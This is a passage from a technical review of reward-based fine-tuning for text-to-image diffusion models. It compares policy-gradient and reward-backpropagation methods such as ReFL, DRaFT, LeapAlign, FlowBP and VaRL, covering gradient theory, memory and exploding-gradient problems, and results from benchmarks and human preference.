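Tighkhorshid and colleagues state that, on the same stochastic sampler, the two approaches estimate the same gradient on average but differ in their variance and in what each sample requires. This holds if the reward is differentiable and the pathwise gradient passes through every step. Practical methods usually violate at least one of these conditions.

The most common departure from the full gradient is truncation, which passes the gradient through only some of the generator's steps. In a generator with two steps that each add θ, the output is x = 2θ plus noise. Raising θ by 0.01 raises x by 0.02, but a gradient that passes through only the last step accounts for 0.01 of that change. The estimate is then half as large as it should be, but in a model with millions of weights that have different effects at different steps, the update can also point in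 a different direction.

Deterministic sampling also breaks the agreement between the two methods. A policy gradient has to train a noisy version of the sampler, while reward backpropagation can train the deterministic one directly. Even if the two samplers produce nearly the same images before training, a change in the weights can affect them differently. Tighkhorshid and colleagues train with noise and generate without it, and they do not assume that this mismatch is harmless.

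Common policy-gradient methods aren't exact either, because PPO's clipping and GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation both change the average update.

More samples reduce variance but not bias. In the noiseless ripple example, a million repetitions at θ = 0.063 would give −1.13 every time. More images, larger groups or a better baseline can reduce the noise in a policy gradient, but correcting a biased reward gradient requires a different calculation.

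DPO doesn't estimate either form of this gradient. Its loss has the same ideal solution as RLHF under the assumptions of its derivation, but a single DPO update need not resemble the gradient of the current generator's average reward. Adding stored pairs makes the update less noisy, but it doesn't make the stored images more like those the generator now produces.

### The value gradient

In 2026, several groups showed that many of these methods estimate the same quantity, the value gradient $\nabla V_t(x_t)$. Here $V_t(x_t)$ is the expected reward of the finished image if the generator continues from the noisy latent $x_t$. The gradient gives the direction of change to the latent that would raise this expectation fastest. Given the value gradient at every step, the generator could steer each latent toward a higher-reward image.

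Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, start from the objective with a KL penalty. In this setting the value also accounts for the penalty on the remaining steps. The network's noise prediction is equivalent, up to a known factor, to the gradient of the log-probability of noisy latents, which diffusion researchers also call the score. The ideal fine-tuned model has the score

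$$s^*(x_t) = s_{\text{ref}}(x_t) + \frac{1}{\alpha}\nabla V_t(x_t)$$

where $s_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's score and α is the strength of the KL penalty. Training then becomes a regression problem, in which the network learns to predict the original score plus an estimate of the correction.

Lee, Chang and colleagues show that ReFL and DRaFT build this estimate from the reward's derivative, while DDPO, DPOK, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO build it from reward values. A mathematical result known as Stein's identity connects the two. For a single Gaussian step it reads

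$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla r(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\big]$$

The one-number generator is an instance of this identity, with μ = 0 and σ = 1.

The theory also explains why the methods emphasize different parts of the trajectory. Gradient estimates computed from the reward's derivatives have low variance, but those that rely on a predicted clean image are badly biased at early steps, when the prediction is still blurry. Methods that use them, such as ReFL, therefore concentrate on the late steps. Gradient estimates computed from complete trajectories and reward values are unbiased, but they are noisiest at the late steps, where the sampler's noise changes the finished image so little that its effect on the reward is hard to detect. For this reason, some improved versions of GRPO give late steps less weight.

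Lee, Chang and colleagues tested this on a two-dimensional problem for which they could compute the true value gradient. With a limited number of samples, looking only a few steps ahead could give more accurate estimates than following every trajectory to its end, because the reduction in variance outweighed the added bias. Subtracting the average reward also improved the estimates without extra computation.

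They then redesigned several existing methods. TempFlow-GRPO branches trajectories to compare alternative continuations, and for training on GenEval they moved more of the branching to early steps. The redesigned version reached 97% accuracy with an estimated fifth of the training the original needed. The size of this reduction is uncertain because they took the original method's results from a published graph instead of running it again. For methods that use the reward's derivative, they computed the derivative at the finished image and gave early steps more influence. The reward then rose faster on both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium.

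### Getting a better direction from reward values

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, compare methods that use only the reward's value. Flow-GRPO's estimate multiplies the advantage by the random noise from one denoising step. DiffusionNFT's corresponds to a formula that uses the finished image instead:

$$\widehat{\nabla V}_t = \frac{1-t}{t^2}\,A\,\big(x_0-\hat{x}_0\big)$$

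Here $\hat{x}_0$ is the clean-image estimate from $x_t$, and $x_0$ is the image the generator produced. Suppose t = 0.5, the estimate for one number in the latent was 0.3, and its value in the finished image was 0.5. With an advantage of 1.34, the formula gives 2 × 1.34 × 0.2 ≈ 0.54, so the latent should move toward the finished image. A negative advantage would move it away.

The connection becomes visible when one expands DiffusionNFT's loss. Writing Δ for the change in predicted velocity, $v_\theta - v_{\text{old}}$, gives

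$$\mathcal{L} = \beta^2\|\Delta\|^2 - 2\beta\,(2r-1)\,\Delta\cdot(v-v_{\text{old}}) + \text{constant}$$

The first term discourages large changes. The second contains the same difference between the finished image and its estimate, with 2r − 1 in place of the advantage. The training loss looks like supervised denoising, but its direction estimates the value gradient.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues measured the difference in variance by generating 128 trajectories for each of four prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and scoring the images with PickScore. The estimate from one step's noise had 13.8 times the variance of the estimate from the finished image. Using the whole group of 24 images, each weighted by how plausibly it came from the noisy latent, lowered the variance by another 67.5%. None of these estimates uses the reward's gradient, so the figures don't show how much reward backpropagation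 would reduce the variance.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues attribute the speed difference between Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT to variance, but their experiments suggest that the weight given to each step also matters. When they used the finished-image estimate with the weights from their derivation, training became unstable and failed. The model learned quickly only after they changed the weights. Flow-GRPO's updates are proportional to √((1 − t)/t), so they are nine times as large at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9, while the faster methods keep theirs bounded.

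A second experiment gave a similar result. Starting from DiffusionNFT without one of its stabilizing penalties, the researchers replaced its estimate with the group-based one. Training became more stable, but performance fell. After they changed the weights too, the model reached a PickScore of 23.52 in 60 GPU-hours, compared with 23.38 in 160 GPU-hours for the original DiffusionNFT. The group-based estimate that worked best in training was a smoother version, which changed less abruptly from step to step. It gave more stable updates, even though it didn't have the lowest variance.

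*DiffusionRVGE* (Wang and Pang, 2026) estimates the reward gradient from reward values. It uses several finished images and their rewards to fit a linear function that predicts differences in reward from differences between the images. Its coefficients give the direction of the update, so the method doesn't need the derivative of the reward model.

Their idealized analysis shows that a few scores reveal little about which direction raises the reward. If the latent has d dimensions and the reward is linear, n independent comparisons recover a direction whose squared cosine with the true one averages n/d, where 1 means perfect alignment. With 24 images there are 23 comparisons, so a latent of 16,384 numbers gives about 0.0014. If finished images vary in only 1,000 independent ways, fitting the differences between those images instead of between noisy latents raises the value to 0.023. The signal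 is still weak, but it can accumulate over many updates.

The type of reward determines which images are worth comparing. PickScore changes smoothly, so Wang and Pang compare small variations along one trajectory. GenEval's object checks often give the same result for all such variations, so for GenEval they compare images generated from independent starting noise. They trained one Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium model on five rewards, and it matched or exceeded DiffusionNFT's joint model on seven of eight measures. Training took 404 GPU-hours, and they estimate that DiffusionNFT's took at least 2,000.

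The unifying theories differ in which methods they cover. Xu, Zhang and colleagues include DiffusionNFT as a special case of their formula. Lee, Chang and colleagues find it closely related to theirs but not identical, and they also exclude Diffusion-DPO. Diffusion-DPO's loss never samples from the current generator, so it has no rewards for that generator's images from which to estimate a value gradient.

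## How many denoising steps should the reward gradient pass through?

The exact reward gradient passes through every denoising step, while ReFL's passes through one. Most later methods backpropagate through one to about ten steps, because backpropagating through the whole trajectory takes a lot of memory and can make the gradient explode. These methods differ mainly in which steps they choose and which image they pass to the reward model.

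### Memory and exploding gradients

Backpropagation needs the activations, which are the intermediate numbers each layer produced in the forward pass. A trajectory of 50 steps calls the network 50 times and produces 50 sets of activations. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) estimates that ordinary training of Stable Diffusion takes about 20 GB of memory for one image. Backpropagating through the whole trajectory would take about 1 TB.

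Two standard techniques reduced this to 15 GB. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small correction BA, so that a layer computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, B might be 1,000 by 8 and A 8 by 1,000, which leaves 16,000 numbers to train instead of a million. LoRA halved the memory, and gradient checkpointing saved most of the rest by keeping only a few activations and recomputing the others during the backward pass. Checkpointing also roughly doubled the computation per update. Memory is a harder problem for newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev, which has 12 billion parameters, about 15 times as many as the denoising network in Stable Diffusion.

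Checkpointing doesn't help with the second obstacle. A flow-matching sampler takes steps of the form $x_{t-h} = x_t - h\,v_\theta(x_t,t)$, so a small change in one latent changes the next by the matrix

$$J_t = I - h\,\frac{\partial v_\theta(x_t,t)}{\partial x_t}$$

Backpropagating through a denoising step multiplies the gradient by that step's Jacobian, so the gradient that reaches an early step has been multiplied by the Jacobians of all the steps after it. If each Jacobian scales the gradient by 1.2, 40 steps multiply it by about 1,470, while a factor of 0.8 per step leaves only about 0.00013 of it. The early steps therefore either dominate the update or contribute almost nothing.

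With Stable Diffusion 1.5, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2024) found in *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that the gradient explodes, with its length rising sharply after it passes through about 15 steps. *You Only Look One Step* (2025) reports the same pattern. Clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, helps somewhat, but it scales the whole gradient by one factor, so steps whose contributions have become very large still dominate.

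### Keeping only the last steps

In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues used LoRA and gradient checkpointing to make it practical for DRaFT to backpropagate through all 50 denoising steps. DRaFT-K backpropagates through only the last K steps. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 10,000 updates with each setting, using HPSv2 as the reward, and measured the HPSv2 score on test prompts.

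| Steps the gradient passes through | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.270 |
| 50 | 0.303 |
| 30 | 0.312 |
| 10 | 0.343 |
| 5 | 0.350 |
| 1 | 0.347 |
| 1, with DRaFT-LV | 0.354 |

Backpropagating through more steps took more compute per update and still gave lower scores. For K above 30, the gradient was nearly perpendicular to the one from the last step alone. This would happen if the exploding terms were mostly noise, because two random directions in a space with so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. But the early steps might also call for different changes, and the angle alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

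DRaFT-LV, the low-variance version, gets more training signal from each generated image. It adds a little noise to the image twice, removes the noise in one step each time, and sums the reward gradients. Clark and colleagues found that this learned about twice as fast as DRaFT-1 for roughly 10% more computation, since generating the image takes most of the computation.

These results are hard to reconcile with the original ReFL experiments. DRaFT-1 is the same as ReFL with the stopping point fixed at the last step, a setting Xu and colleagues found very unstable. DRaFT-1 may be stable because it uses LoRA, which restricts how far the weights can move. Clipping can't be the explanation, because DRaFT-1 trained almost identically with clipping limits from 0.001 to 1,000.

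Prabhudesai and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about K. When their method, AlignProp, backpropagated through all 50 steps, the model collapsed within two epochs and produced the same image for every prompt. They then drew the number of steps at random between 0 and 50 for each update, so that early steps sometimes got a gradient. After 100 epochs, the average reward was 3.30 with random sampling, compared with 3.14 with the last 10 steps and 2.91 with only the last one. People also preferred AlignProp's images to ReFL's 71% of the time for quality and 65% for agreement with the prompt.

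Part of the disagreement comes from whether methods are compared by training time or by number of updates. Wu and colleagues gave every method two hours on four A100 GPUs, and AlignProp came last on HPS v2.1 with 0.340, while two versions of ReFL reached 0.392 and 0.394. AlignProp's updates are slow, so it made fewer of them. But small K still did better in the DRaFT comparison, which counted updates instead of hours. The best K probably also depends on training settings such as the learning rate.

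### What the early steps decide

A late denoising step can change the image only a little. The clean-image estimate is $x_t - t\,v_\theta$, so changing the predicted velocity by 1 changes the estimate by 0.9 at t = 0.9 but only by 0.1 at t = 0.1. By a late step, the latent also already contains the layout, and ReFL treats that latent as fixed. The gradient can therefore improve the fur of a cat but can't move the cat to the other side of a sofa.

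Prabhudesai and colleagues switched off their trained LoRA corrections for ten denoising steps at a time. They found that the early steps mostly affected what the image depicted, and the late steps its fine detail.

Training only the last step also changes the earlier ones, because all the steps share weights. When Clark and colleagues applied DRaFT-1's corrections only at the end of sampling, the images didn't change much unless the corrections were on for at least the last 10 to 20 steps. The corrections therefore had an effect at steps that had never received a gradient. This is a side effect of the shared weights. According to Lee and colleagues' unified theory, DRaFT-K gives the earlier steps no reward guidance, so training doesn't test whether the change helps there.

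Wu and colleagues designed a reward that shows the problem clearly. It measures the difference between an image and its mirror image, divided by the spread of the pixel values so that a blank picture can't get the best score. A lower value means a more symmetrical image. ReFL, DRaFT-LV, DRaFT-10 and AlignProp all ended between 0.73 and 0.78, while Wu and colleagues' own method, DRTune, reached 0.06.

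DRTune trains a few evenly spaced steps, five out of 50 in this experiment, and blocks the gradient at the network's input:

$$x_{t-1} = a_t\,x_t + b_t\,\varepsilon_\theta(\mathrm{sg}(x_t),t) + c_t\,\varepsilon$$

Here sg ("stop gradient") means that the $x_t$ inside it is treated as a constant. The constants $a_t$, $b_t$ and $c_t$ come from the sampler. The gradient can travel back only through the term $a_t x_t$, which multiplies it by a known number, so no Jacobians accumulate and the backward pass can skip the steps it isn't training. DRTune also stops sampling early, as ReFL does, so the reward model scores a clean-image estimate from a late step instead of the finished image.

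With the same block, AlignProp needed about half as many iterations, and DRaFT was able to learn with the reward gradient passing through all the denoising steps, which it had failed to do before.

On rewards trained on human preferences, though, DRTune's lead was small. It reached 0.406 on HPS v2.1, compared with 0.394 for the better version of ReFL, and their PickScores were nearly equal. Early steps matter a lot for a property like symmetry, but they seem to matter much less for the scores people usually train on, either because the original layouts were already acceptable or because the reward models aren't very sensitive to layout.

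### Jumping to the finished image

An early step needs some route to a picture that the reward model can judge, and a single jump from a very noisy latent gives a blurry one. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, solve this by adding the noise themselves. Their method, SRPO, starts from a generated image and mixes in noise ε that it remembers. The network removes only a small share δ of that noise, and ordinary subtraction removes the rest:

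$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \delta\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - (t-\delta)\,\varepsilon}{1-t}$$

At t = 0.8, a jump that relies entirely on the network multiplies its error by 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the jump relies on the network for only δ = 0.05, the factor is 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. The estimate is therefore sharp even at high noise, and the gradient passes through one network call. The smaller factor also reduces the network's effect on the image, so the reward gradient shrinks with the error. SRPO also scores each image twice, once with a desirable phrase added to the prompt and once with an undesirable one, and trains on the difference between the scores.

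Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LeapAlign*, instead follow the path the sampler really took, in two long leaps. One round goes as follows:

1. Generate an image with the ordinary sampler, in 25 steps, without storing what a gradient would need.
2. Pick two times at random along the path, k and j, with k the noisier.
3. Leap from $x_k$ to an estimate of $x_j$, and from $x_j$ to an estimate of the finished image, with one network call each.
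4. Add a constant to each estimate so that it equals the value the sampler really reached.
5. Score the real finished image, and send the gradient back through the two leaps.

Suppose a leap predicts 0.42 for one number in the finished latent, but the sampler reached 0.50. The fourth stage adds 0.08 so that the reward model receives the true value of 0.50, while the gradient flows through the formula for the leap. Because k and j can fall anywhere, every step eventually gets trained. Memory use stays the same regardless of the trajectory's length. Pairs whose leaps have large errors get less weight in the loss.

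Unlike DRTune, LeapAlign keeps some of the gradient that links one step to another. Write $v_k$ and $v_j$ for the two predicted velocities. The finished latent then depends on the weights through

$$\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta} = -j\,\frac{\partial v_j}{\partial\theta} - (k-j)\,\frac{\partial v_k}{\partial\theta} + \alpha\,j\,(k-j)\,\frac{\partial v_j}{\partial x_j}\,\frac{\partial v_k}{\partial\theta}$$

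α scales the last term, the nested gradient. The true gradient has α = 1, and DRTune in effect sets α to 0.

Suppose the latent is a single number, k = 0.8 and j = 0.5, and a change in the weights raises both velocities by 0.01. The direct effect of the later leap is to lower $x_0$by 0.005, and that of the earlier leap is to lower it by 0.003. But the earlier leap also lowers $x_j$, the network's input for the later leap, by 0.003. If $v_j$ falls by 2 for each unit that $x_j$ falls, it drops by 0.006, which raises $x_0$ by 0.5 × 0.006 = 0.003. This cancels the earlier leap's direct effect, so the total change in $x_0$ is −0.005. Ignoring the nested term gives −0.008.

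Liang and colleagues got the best results with α = 0.3, which gives −0.0071 in the example. On FLUX.1-dev, with HPS v2.1 as the reward, this setting scored 0.409. Setting α to 0 lowered the score to 0.406, still well above the 0.388 they measured for DRTune, so most of the improvement over DRTune came from other parts of the design. Adding a third leap used more memory without raising the score. Even a single leap did better than DRTune and ReFL.

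LeapAlign tested layout by training on prompts written in the style of GenEval. Its method raised FLUX.1-dev's accuracy from 65% to 74%, while DRTune reached 71%. Drawing the timesteps k and j from the whole trajectory worked better than drawing them from the later half. Images from ReFL and DRaFT-LV kept roughly the original model's layouts.

### Four choices

Wang and colleagues observe that all of these methods run the sampler normally and then build a path for the gradient that uses fewer computing resources. Their framework, FlowBP, describes that path by four choices: which image the reward model scores, which steps carry gradient, how much weight each of those steps gets, and how strongly the gradient links one step to another. The table leaves out the weights. For DRaFT-LV, "finished image" includes its lightly re-noised copies.

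| Method | Steps that carry gradient | Image scored | Link between steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | One random late step | Clean-image estimate | None |
| DRaFT | All | Finished image | Full |
| DRaFT-K | The last K | Finished image | Full within those K |
| DRaFT-LV | The last | Finished image | None |
| AlignProp | A random number of the last steps | Finished image | Full within those steps |
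| DRTune | Several, evenly spaced | Clean-image estimate | None |
| LeapAlign | Two, anywhere | Finished image | One, reduced |
| FlowBP-Sparse | Several, anywhere | Finished image | None |
| FlowBP-Bridge | Several, on both sides of a random split | Finished image | One, reduced |
| FlowBP-Lagrange | Several within two leaps | Finished image | One, reduced |

The three FlowBP methods respond to a weakness in LeapAlign, which computes the reward model's gradient at the image the sampler produced but applies it to the image the leaps predict. These images can differ greatly when a leap is long and the path curves. Wang and colleagues saw the reward collapse during a LeapAlign run at the same time as the gap between the images spiked.

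FlowBP-Sparse avoids the gap by replaying the sampler's own small steps. It stores every velocity from the original run and recomputes only a few of them with gradient tracking. The values don't change, so the replay ends at exactly the same image. FlowBP-Bridge adds one nested gradient across a split in the trajectory.

FlowBP-Lagrange keeps the two leaps but fits a curve through several velocities in each. Suppose a leap covers 0.6 units of time, and the velocity is 2.0 at the start, 1.4 in the middle and 1.0 at the end. LeapAlign uses only the first velocity, so it would move the latent by 0.6 × 2.0 = 1.2. Simpson's rule, which also fits a curve through the velocities, gives 0.1 × (2.0 + 4 × 1.4 + 1.0) = 0.86.

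Wang and colleagues trained three generators with HPS v2.1 as the reward, then scored images for 400 test prompts with both HPS v2.1 and ImageReward. Training did not use ImageReward, so its scores give some indication of whether the improvement is specific to HPS v2.1. Each cell shows the HPS v2.1 score followed by the ImageReward score.

| Method | SD3.5-M | FLUX.1-dev | FLUX.2-Klein |
|---|---|---|---|
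| Original | 0.288 / 0.95 | 0.302 / 1.01 | 0.287 / 1.14 |
| ReFL | 0.387 / 1.38 | 0.393 / 1.39 | 0.427 / 1.62 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.382 / 1.37 | 0.390 / 1.39 | 0.423 / 1.63 |
| DRTune | 0.387 / 1.38 | 0.392 / 1.43 | 0.412 / 1.63 |
| LeapAlign | 0.392 / 1.44 | 0.406 / 1.44 | 0.425 / 1.66 |
| FlowBP-Sparse | 0.394 / 1.43 | 0.408 / 1.47 | 0.438 / 1.66 |
| FlowBP-Bridge | 0.397 / 1.44 | 0.412 / 1.52 | 0.439 / 1.65 |
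| FlowBP-Lagrange | 0.400 / 1.45 | 0.413 / 1.49 | 0.432 / 1.64 |

A FlowBP method has the highest score on the training reward for every generator, but ReFL achieves most of the gain by passing the gradient through one late step. On FLUX.1-dev, ReFL achieves 82% of FlowBP-Lagrange's gain in HPS v2.1, the training reward, and 76% of FlowBP-Bridge's gain in ImageReward, a held-out measure. ReFL also beats LeapAlign on PickScore, another held-out measure, on all three generators. The other two held-out scores are UnifiedReward's separate ratings of prompt agreement and image quality. FlowBP methods score highest on both, except that LeapAlign has the best prompt agreement on FLUX.2-Klein. All five scores come from models, and no people compared the images.

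Wang and colleagues changed only which image the reward model scores in ReFL, using the finished image instead of the clean-image estimate and still passing the gradient through the same kind of late step. On FLUX.1-dev, all five scores rose. HPS v2.1 went from 0.393 to 0.399, and PickScore went from 23.69 to 23.81, slightly higher than any of the three FlowBP methods. The same change improved DRTune on every measure. Scoring the finished image evidently helps whichever steps carry the gradient.

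The results on layout are less clear-cut than LeapAlign's own. In this comparison, training used general prompts, and FLUX.1-dev's GenEval accuracy rose from 63% to 67% with LeapAlign, 68% with DRaFT-LV and 70% with FlowBP-Lagrange. With about 2,200 test images, a one-point difference could easily be chance, but LeapAlign still showed no advantage over DRaFT-LV, which trains only the last step. Passing the gradient to early steps may help mainly when the training prompts specify layout, as Liang and colleagues' did.

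### Aiming for a distribution instead of the highest score

As with RAFT, if any of these methods maximized the reward perfectly, their images would lose their variety. ReFL and several of its successors cap the reward, which delays the problem but doesn't change the goal. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) instead trains the model to sample from the reward-weighted distribution that also underlies DPO. Two images with nearly equal scores then keep nearly the same relative odds as before training, whereas pure maximization would eliminate the lower-scoring one.

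Liang and colleagues describe the method as stochastic optimal control, the mathematics of steering a random process at the lowest cost. The trained model adds a correction to the original velocity at every step, pays a cost for the size of each correction, and collects the reward at the end. Training works in three stages:

1. Generate an image with a random sampler.
2. Take the reward's gradient at the finished image and carry it back, one step at a time, through the frozen original model. This gives every latent on the path its own gradient, called the adjoint.
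3. Train the network so that its correction at each step matches the adjoint, suitably scaled.

The backward calculation involves the latents but not the trainable weights, so it can discard each step's activations before moving to the next. It still multiplies Jacobians across steps, but they belong to a fixed model and don't drift during training. The sampler must add enough noise to make the finished image independent of the starting noise. Otherwise, the trained model would produce a different distribution from the intended one.

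### Training a stand-in for the remaining steps

*VaRL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the remaining steps with a second network, the student. A frozen copy of the current generator produces complete trajectories, and the student learns to predict the end of each trajectory from any point along it. For a latent $x_t$ that leads to the finished image $x_0$, the student's target is the average velocity $(x_t - x_0)/t$. If one value in the latent is 0.9 at $t = 0.8$ and 0.1 in the finished image, the target for that value is 1.0.

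To update the generator, VaRL takes one ordinary denoising step, uses the student to jump to the end of denoising, and scores the result. The gradient passes back through the reward model, the decoder, the student and that one step. Guo and colleagues train only on high-noise steps, where one-jump estimates fail and the layout forms. They retrain the student on new trajectories as the generator changes. This makes each round slower than ReFL's, but it is meant to stop the generator from improving its score through a path that the real sampler never takes.

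On FLUX.1-dev, VaRL scored 0.423 on HPS v2.1 and LeapAlign scored 0.409. In a separate run on GenEval-style prompts, VaRL reached 79% accuracy against LeapAlign's 74%, and 84% against 73% on counting. However, Guo and colleagues took LeapAlign's figures from earlier work that trained for 300 iterations, whereas VaRL's reward kept rising for more than 10,000 updates. Some of VaRL's lead may come from longer training, although being able to train that long without a collapse is an advantage.

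Fifteen people also compared VaRL with a ReFL-style method on a video generator, using 20 prompts. VaRL's wins exceeded its losses by 30% of all judgments for looks and by 21% for motion.

### Turning the gradient into a fixed target

*On-Policy Self-Distillation in Diffusion Models* (2026) introduces DiffusionOPSD, which updates the generator without passing the reward gradient through it. A slowly updated copy of the generator makes an image and, at a late step, an estimate of the clean image. The method computes the reward's gradient at that estimate and uses it to pick two points the same short, limited distance away, one in the direction that raises the score and one in the direction that lowers it. The generator then trains by regression, with both points held fixed, to move toward the first and away from the second.

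Only the gradient's direction matters, so gradients with lengths of 0.01 and 50 produce targets equally far away. The updates varied 34% less from prompt to prompt than ReFL's when the targets' distance was limited, but 19% more when the targets were fixed without that limit. The generator's update also uses 15% less peak memory because it doesn't involve the reward model or decoder.

Unlike VaRL, DiffusionOPSD works at low noise, where the estimate resembles a finished picture, so it does little to give the early steps their own gradient. In one test, it trained SD3.5-M for 300 updates on PickScore, the CLIP score and HPS v2.1 together. The model then scored 1.51 on ImageReward, which was not used in training, compared with 1.23 for DRaFT and 0.81 for ReFL. ReFL's score is surprisingly low, because the untuned model scored 0.85 with guidance, and ReFL raised the same model from 0.95 to 1.38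 on other prompts in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The comparison probably understates what ReFL can do, but human judges also preferred DiffusionOPSD's images to those of ReFL and DRaFT, with win rates of up to 81% for freedom from visible artifacts.

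## Which approach gives better images in direct comparisons?

No approach gives better images in every direct comparison. Reward backpropagation tends to raise the reward score quickly, but in a large 2024 study, people preferred images from a model trained with a policy gradient. Newer methods that use only reward values learn several times faster than Flow-GRPO, though researchers have rarely tested them against backpropagation.

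A fair test would use the same starting model, reward and computing budget for every method, and have people judge the images. Few experiments do all of this, and many compare only closely related methods. For example, Wang and colleagues tested FlowBP against ReFL and other forms of backpropagation.

### Five methods with the same reward

Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, tuned Stable Diffusion 2 with five methods. Each method used ImageReward as its reward, 1.5 million prompts from DiffusionDB and 128 A100 GPUs. They trained with each method until the reward stopped rising, except with RAFT, which diverged.

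Their own method was a policy gradient much like DDPO. It used too many prompts to keep a running average of the rewards for each one, so it normalized rewards across each batch. It also mixed in ordinary denoising training on real images, as ReFL does.

Raters compared the policy-gradient model's images with those from each other model for 400 prompts, with five raters per comparison. Under their instructions, fidelity and appearance usually mattered more than agreement with the prompt. The table also gives average ImageReward scores on DiffusionDB and on PartiPrompts, a benchmark whose prompts were not used in training.

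| Method | ImageReward, DiffusionDB | ImageReward, PartiPrompts | Human rank | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.17 | 0.41 | – | – |
| Policy gradient | 0.85 | 0.73 | 1 | 12.1 hours |
| Reward weighting | 0.44 | 0.62 | 2 | 33.8 hours |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.82 | 0.63 | 3 | 8.4 hours |
| ReFL | 1.29 | 0.83 | 4 | 6.9 hours |
| RAFT | 0.34 | 0.50 | 5 | 5.5 hours (diverged) |

ReFL had by far the highest ImageReward score but ranked fourth in human preference. Its images had too much detail and high-frequency noise, which evidently did not lower the score. People preferred the policy-gradient model's images to the original model's 80.3% of the time.

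Zhang and colleagues suspected that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because they use the reward model's gradient directly. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because training every method until its reward levels off gives a fast optimizer more opportunity to exploit the reward model's faults. In ReFL's original experiment, the average score reached only 0.61, and people liked the results. A comparison at equal scores, with ReFL stopped at about 0.85, would have been more informative.

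The policy gradient's images also became grainy and less realistic when Zhang and colleagues removed the training on real images. DRaFT-LV had no such training, used LoRA, and fit only 3 images on each GPU, compared with 16 for the policy gradient. The two methods therefore differed in much more than their gradients.

Reward weighting's second place is surprising because the same method made the model worse in ReFL's original experiment. Both experiments rescaled ImageReward's scores to weights between 0 and 1, so the rescaling alone can't explain the earlier failure. Zhang and colleagues trained on a far larger set of prompts, which may have helped.

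They also trained for object composition, using an object detector's confidence that the requested objects were present as the reward. On objects absent from training, the average confidence rose from 0.10 to 0.14 with reward weighting and to 0.23 with the policy gradient. They did not test ReFL or DRaFT with this reward.

### Moving toward the better of two images

McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, estimate a useful direction without differentiating the reward. In mathematics, a finite difference estimates a slope by comparing a function's values at two nearby points. The researchers, from NVIDIA and the University of California, Berkeley, apply this idea to pairs of similar images:

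1. Generate two images from the same prompt and starting noise, adding a little different random noise along the way. The images usually share a layout but differ in details.
2. Score both finished images.
3. Subtract one image's latent from the other's, and multiply the result by the difference in reward.
4. At every denoising step of both trajectories, train the generator to shift the image in that direction.

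With $x_0$ and $x_0'$ for the two finished latents, the direction is

$$d = \big(r(x_0')-r(x_0)\big)\,\big(x_0'-x_0\big)$$

Suppose one number in the latent is 0.3 in the first image and 0.5 in the second, and the rewards are 21.0 and 21.4. The product of the two differences is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so training raises the number toward its value in the better image. If the rewards were swapped, the product would be −0.08 and training would lower the number.

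For two very similar images, the difference in reward is approximately g · (x₀′ − x₀), where g is the reward's gradient. The dot product of g and the direction d is then approximately the square of that difference, which can't be negative, so to a first approximation d never points toward a lower reward. Flow-GRPO instead follows the random noise from individual denoising steps, and McAllister and colleagues estimate that close to half of its individual updates may work against the reward. These errors slow training and let the image style drift.

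The method also divides d by the mean squared difference between the two latents. Otherwise, pairs that differ more would count too heavily, because a larger change in the image usually brings a larger change in the reward.

Applying the same direction at every step relies on the assumption that nudging a half-finished image one way will nudge the finished image roughly the same way. Some image-editing methods also rely on this, for example when a user adds a green blob to a noisy image and the generator turns it into a tree. McAllister and colleagues acknowledge counterexamples but expect the assumption to hold well enough in practice.

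### Where does backpropagation fail?

McAllister and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without guidance or a KL penalty. The reward combined PickScore with a VLM's confidence that the image matched its prompt. They evaluated the results with a different measure, the prompt-alignment score from OneIG-Bench. They then replaced parts of the method one at a time.

| Version | Score at 200 epochs | Highest score |
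|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 71.1 | 79.6 |
| Flow-GRPO with the new random sampler | 76.7 | 82.9 |
| Finite differences, full method | 82.1 | 84.3 |
| Same, with the true reward gradient | 81.5 | 83.7 |
| Same, with that gradient backpropagated through all sampling steps | 66.7 | 68.8 |

The last two rows separate two parts of backpropagation that most experiments test together. Using the reward model's true gradient at the finished image worked about as well as the finite difference. Performance collapsed only when the gradient also passed back through the 40 sampling steps, so in this experiment the reward model's gradient was usable, and the problem came from backpropagating it through the generator.

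Wang and Pang found a similar pattern with DiffusionRVGE. They compared applying its estimated direction unchanged at every step with first carrying it back through the remaining sampling steps. After 81 GPU-hours, the average PickScore was 23.65 with the unchanged direction and 23.18 with the direction carried back. Carrying it back took 2.1 times as much compute per update, but it also scored lower after the same number of updates, with 23.18 compared to 23.48 for the unchanged direction.

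In this second experiment, Wang and Pang rescaled every transported direction to its original length, so exploding gradients can't explain the difference. The transported directions themselves were less useful for training, perhaps because they depended too closely on the details of one trajectory.

Neither result is evidence against ReFL or DRaFT-LV, whose gradients pass through only one denoising step. Both results agree with the earlier DRaFT experiments, in which shorter gradient paths gave higher scores.

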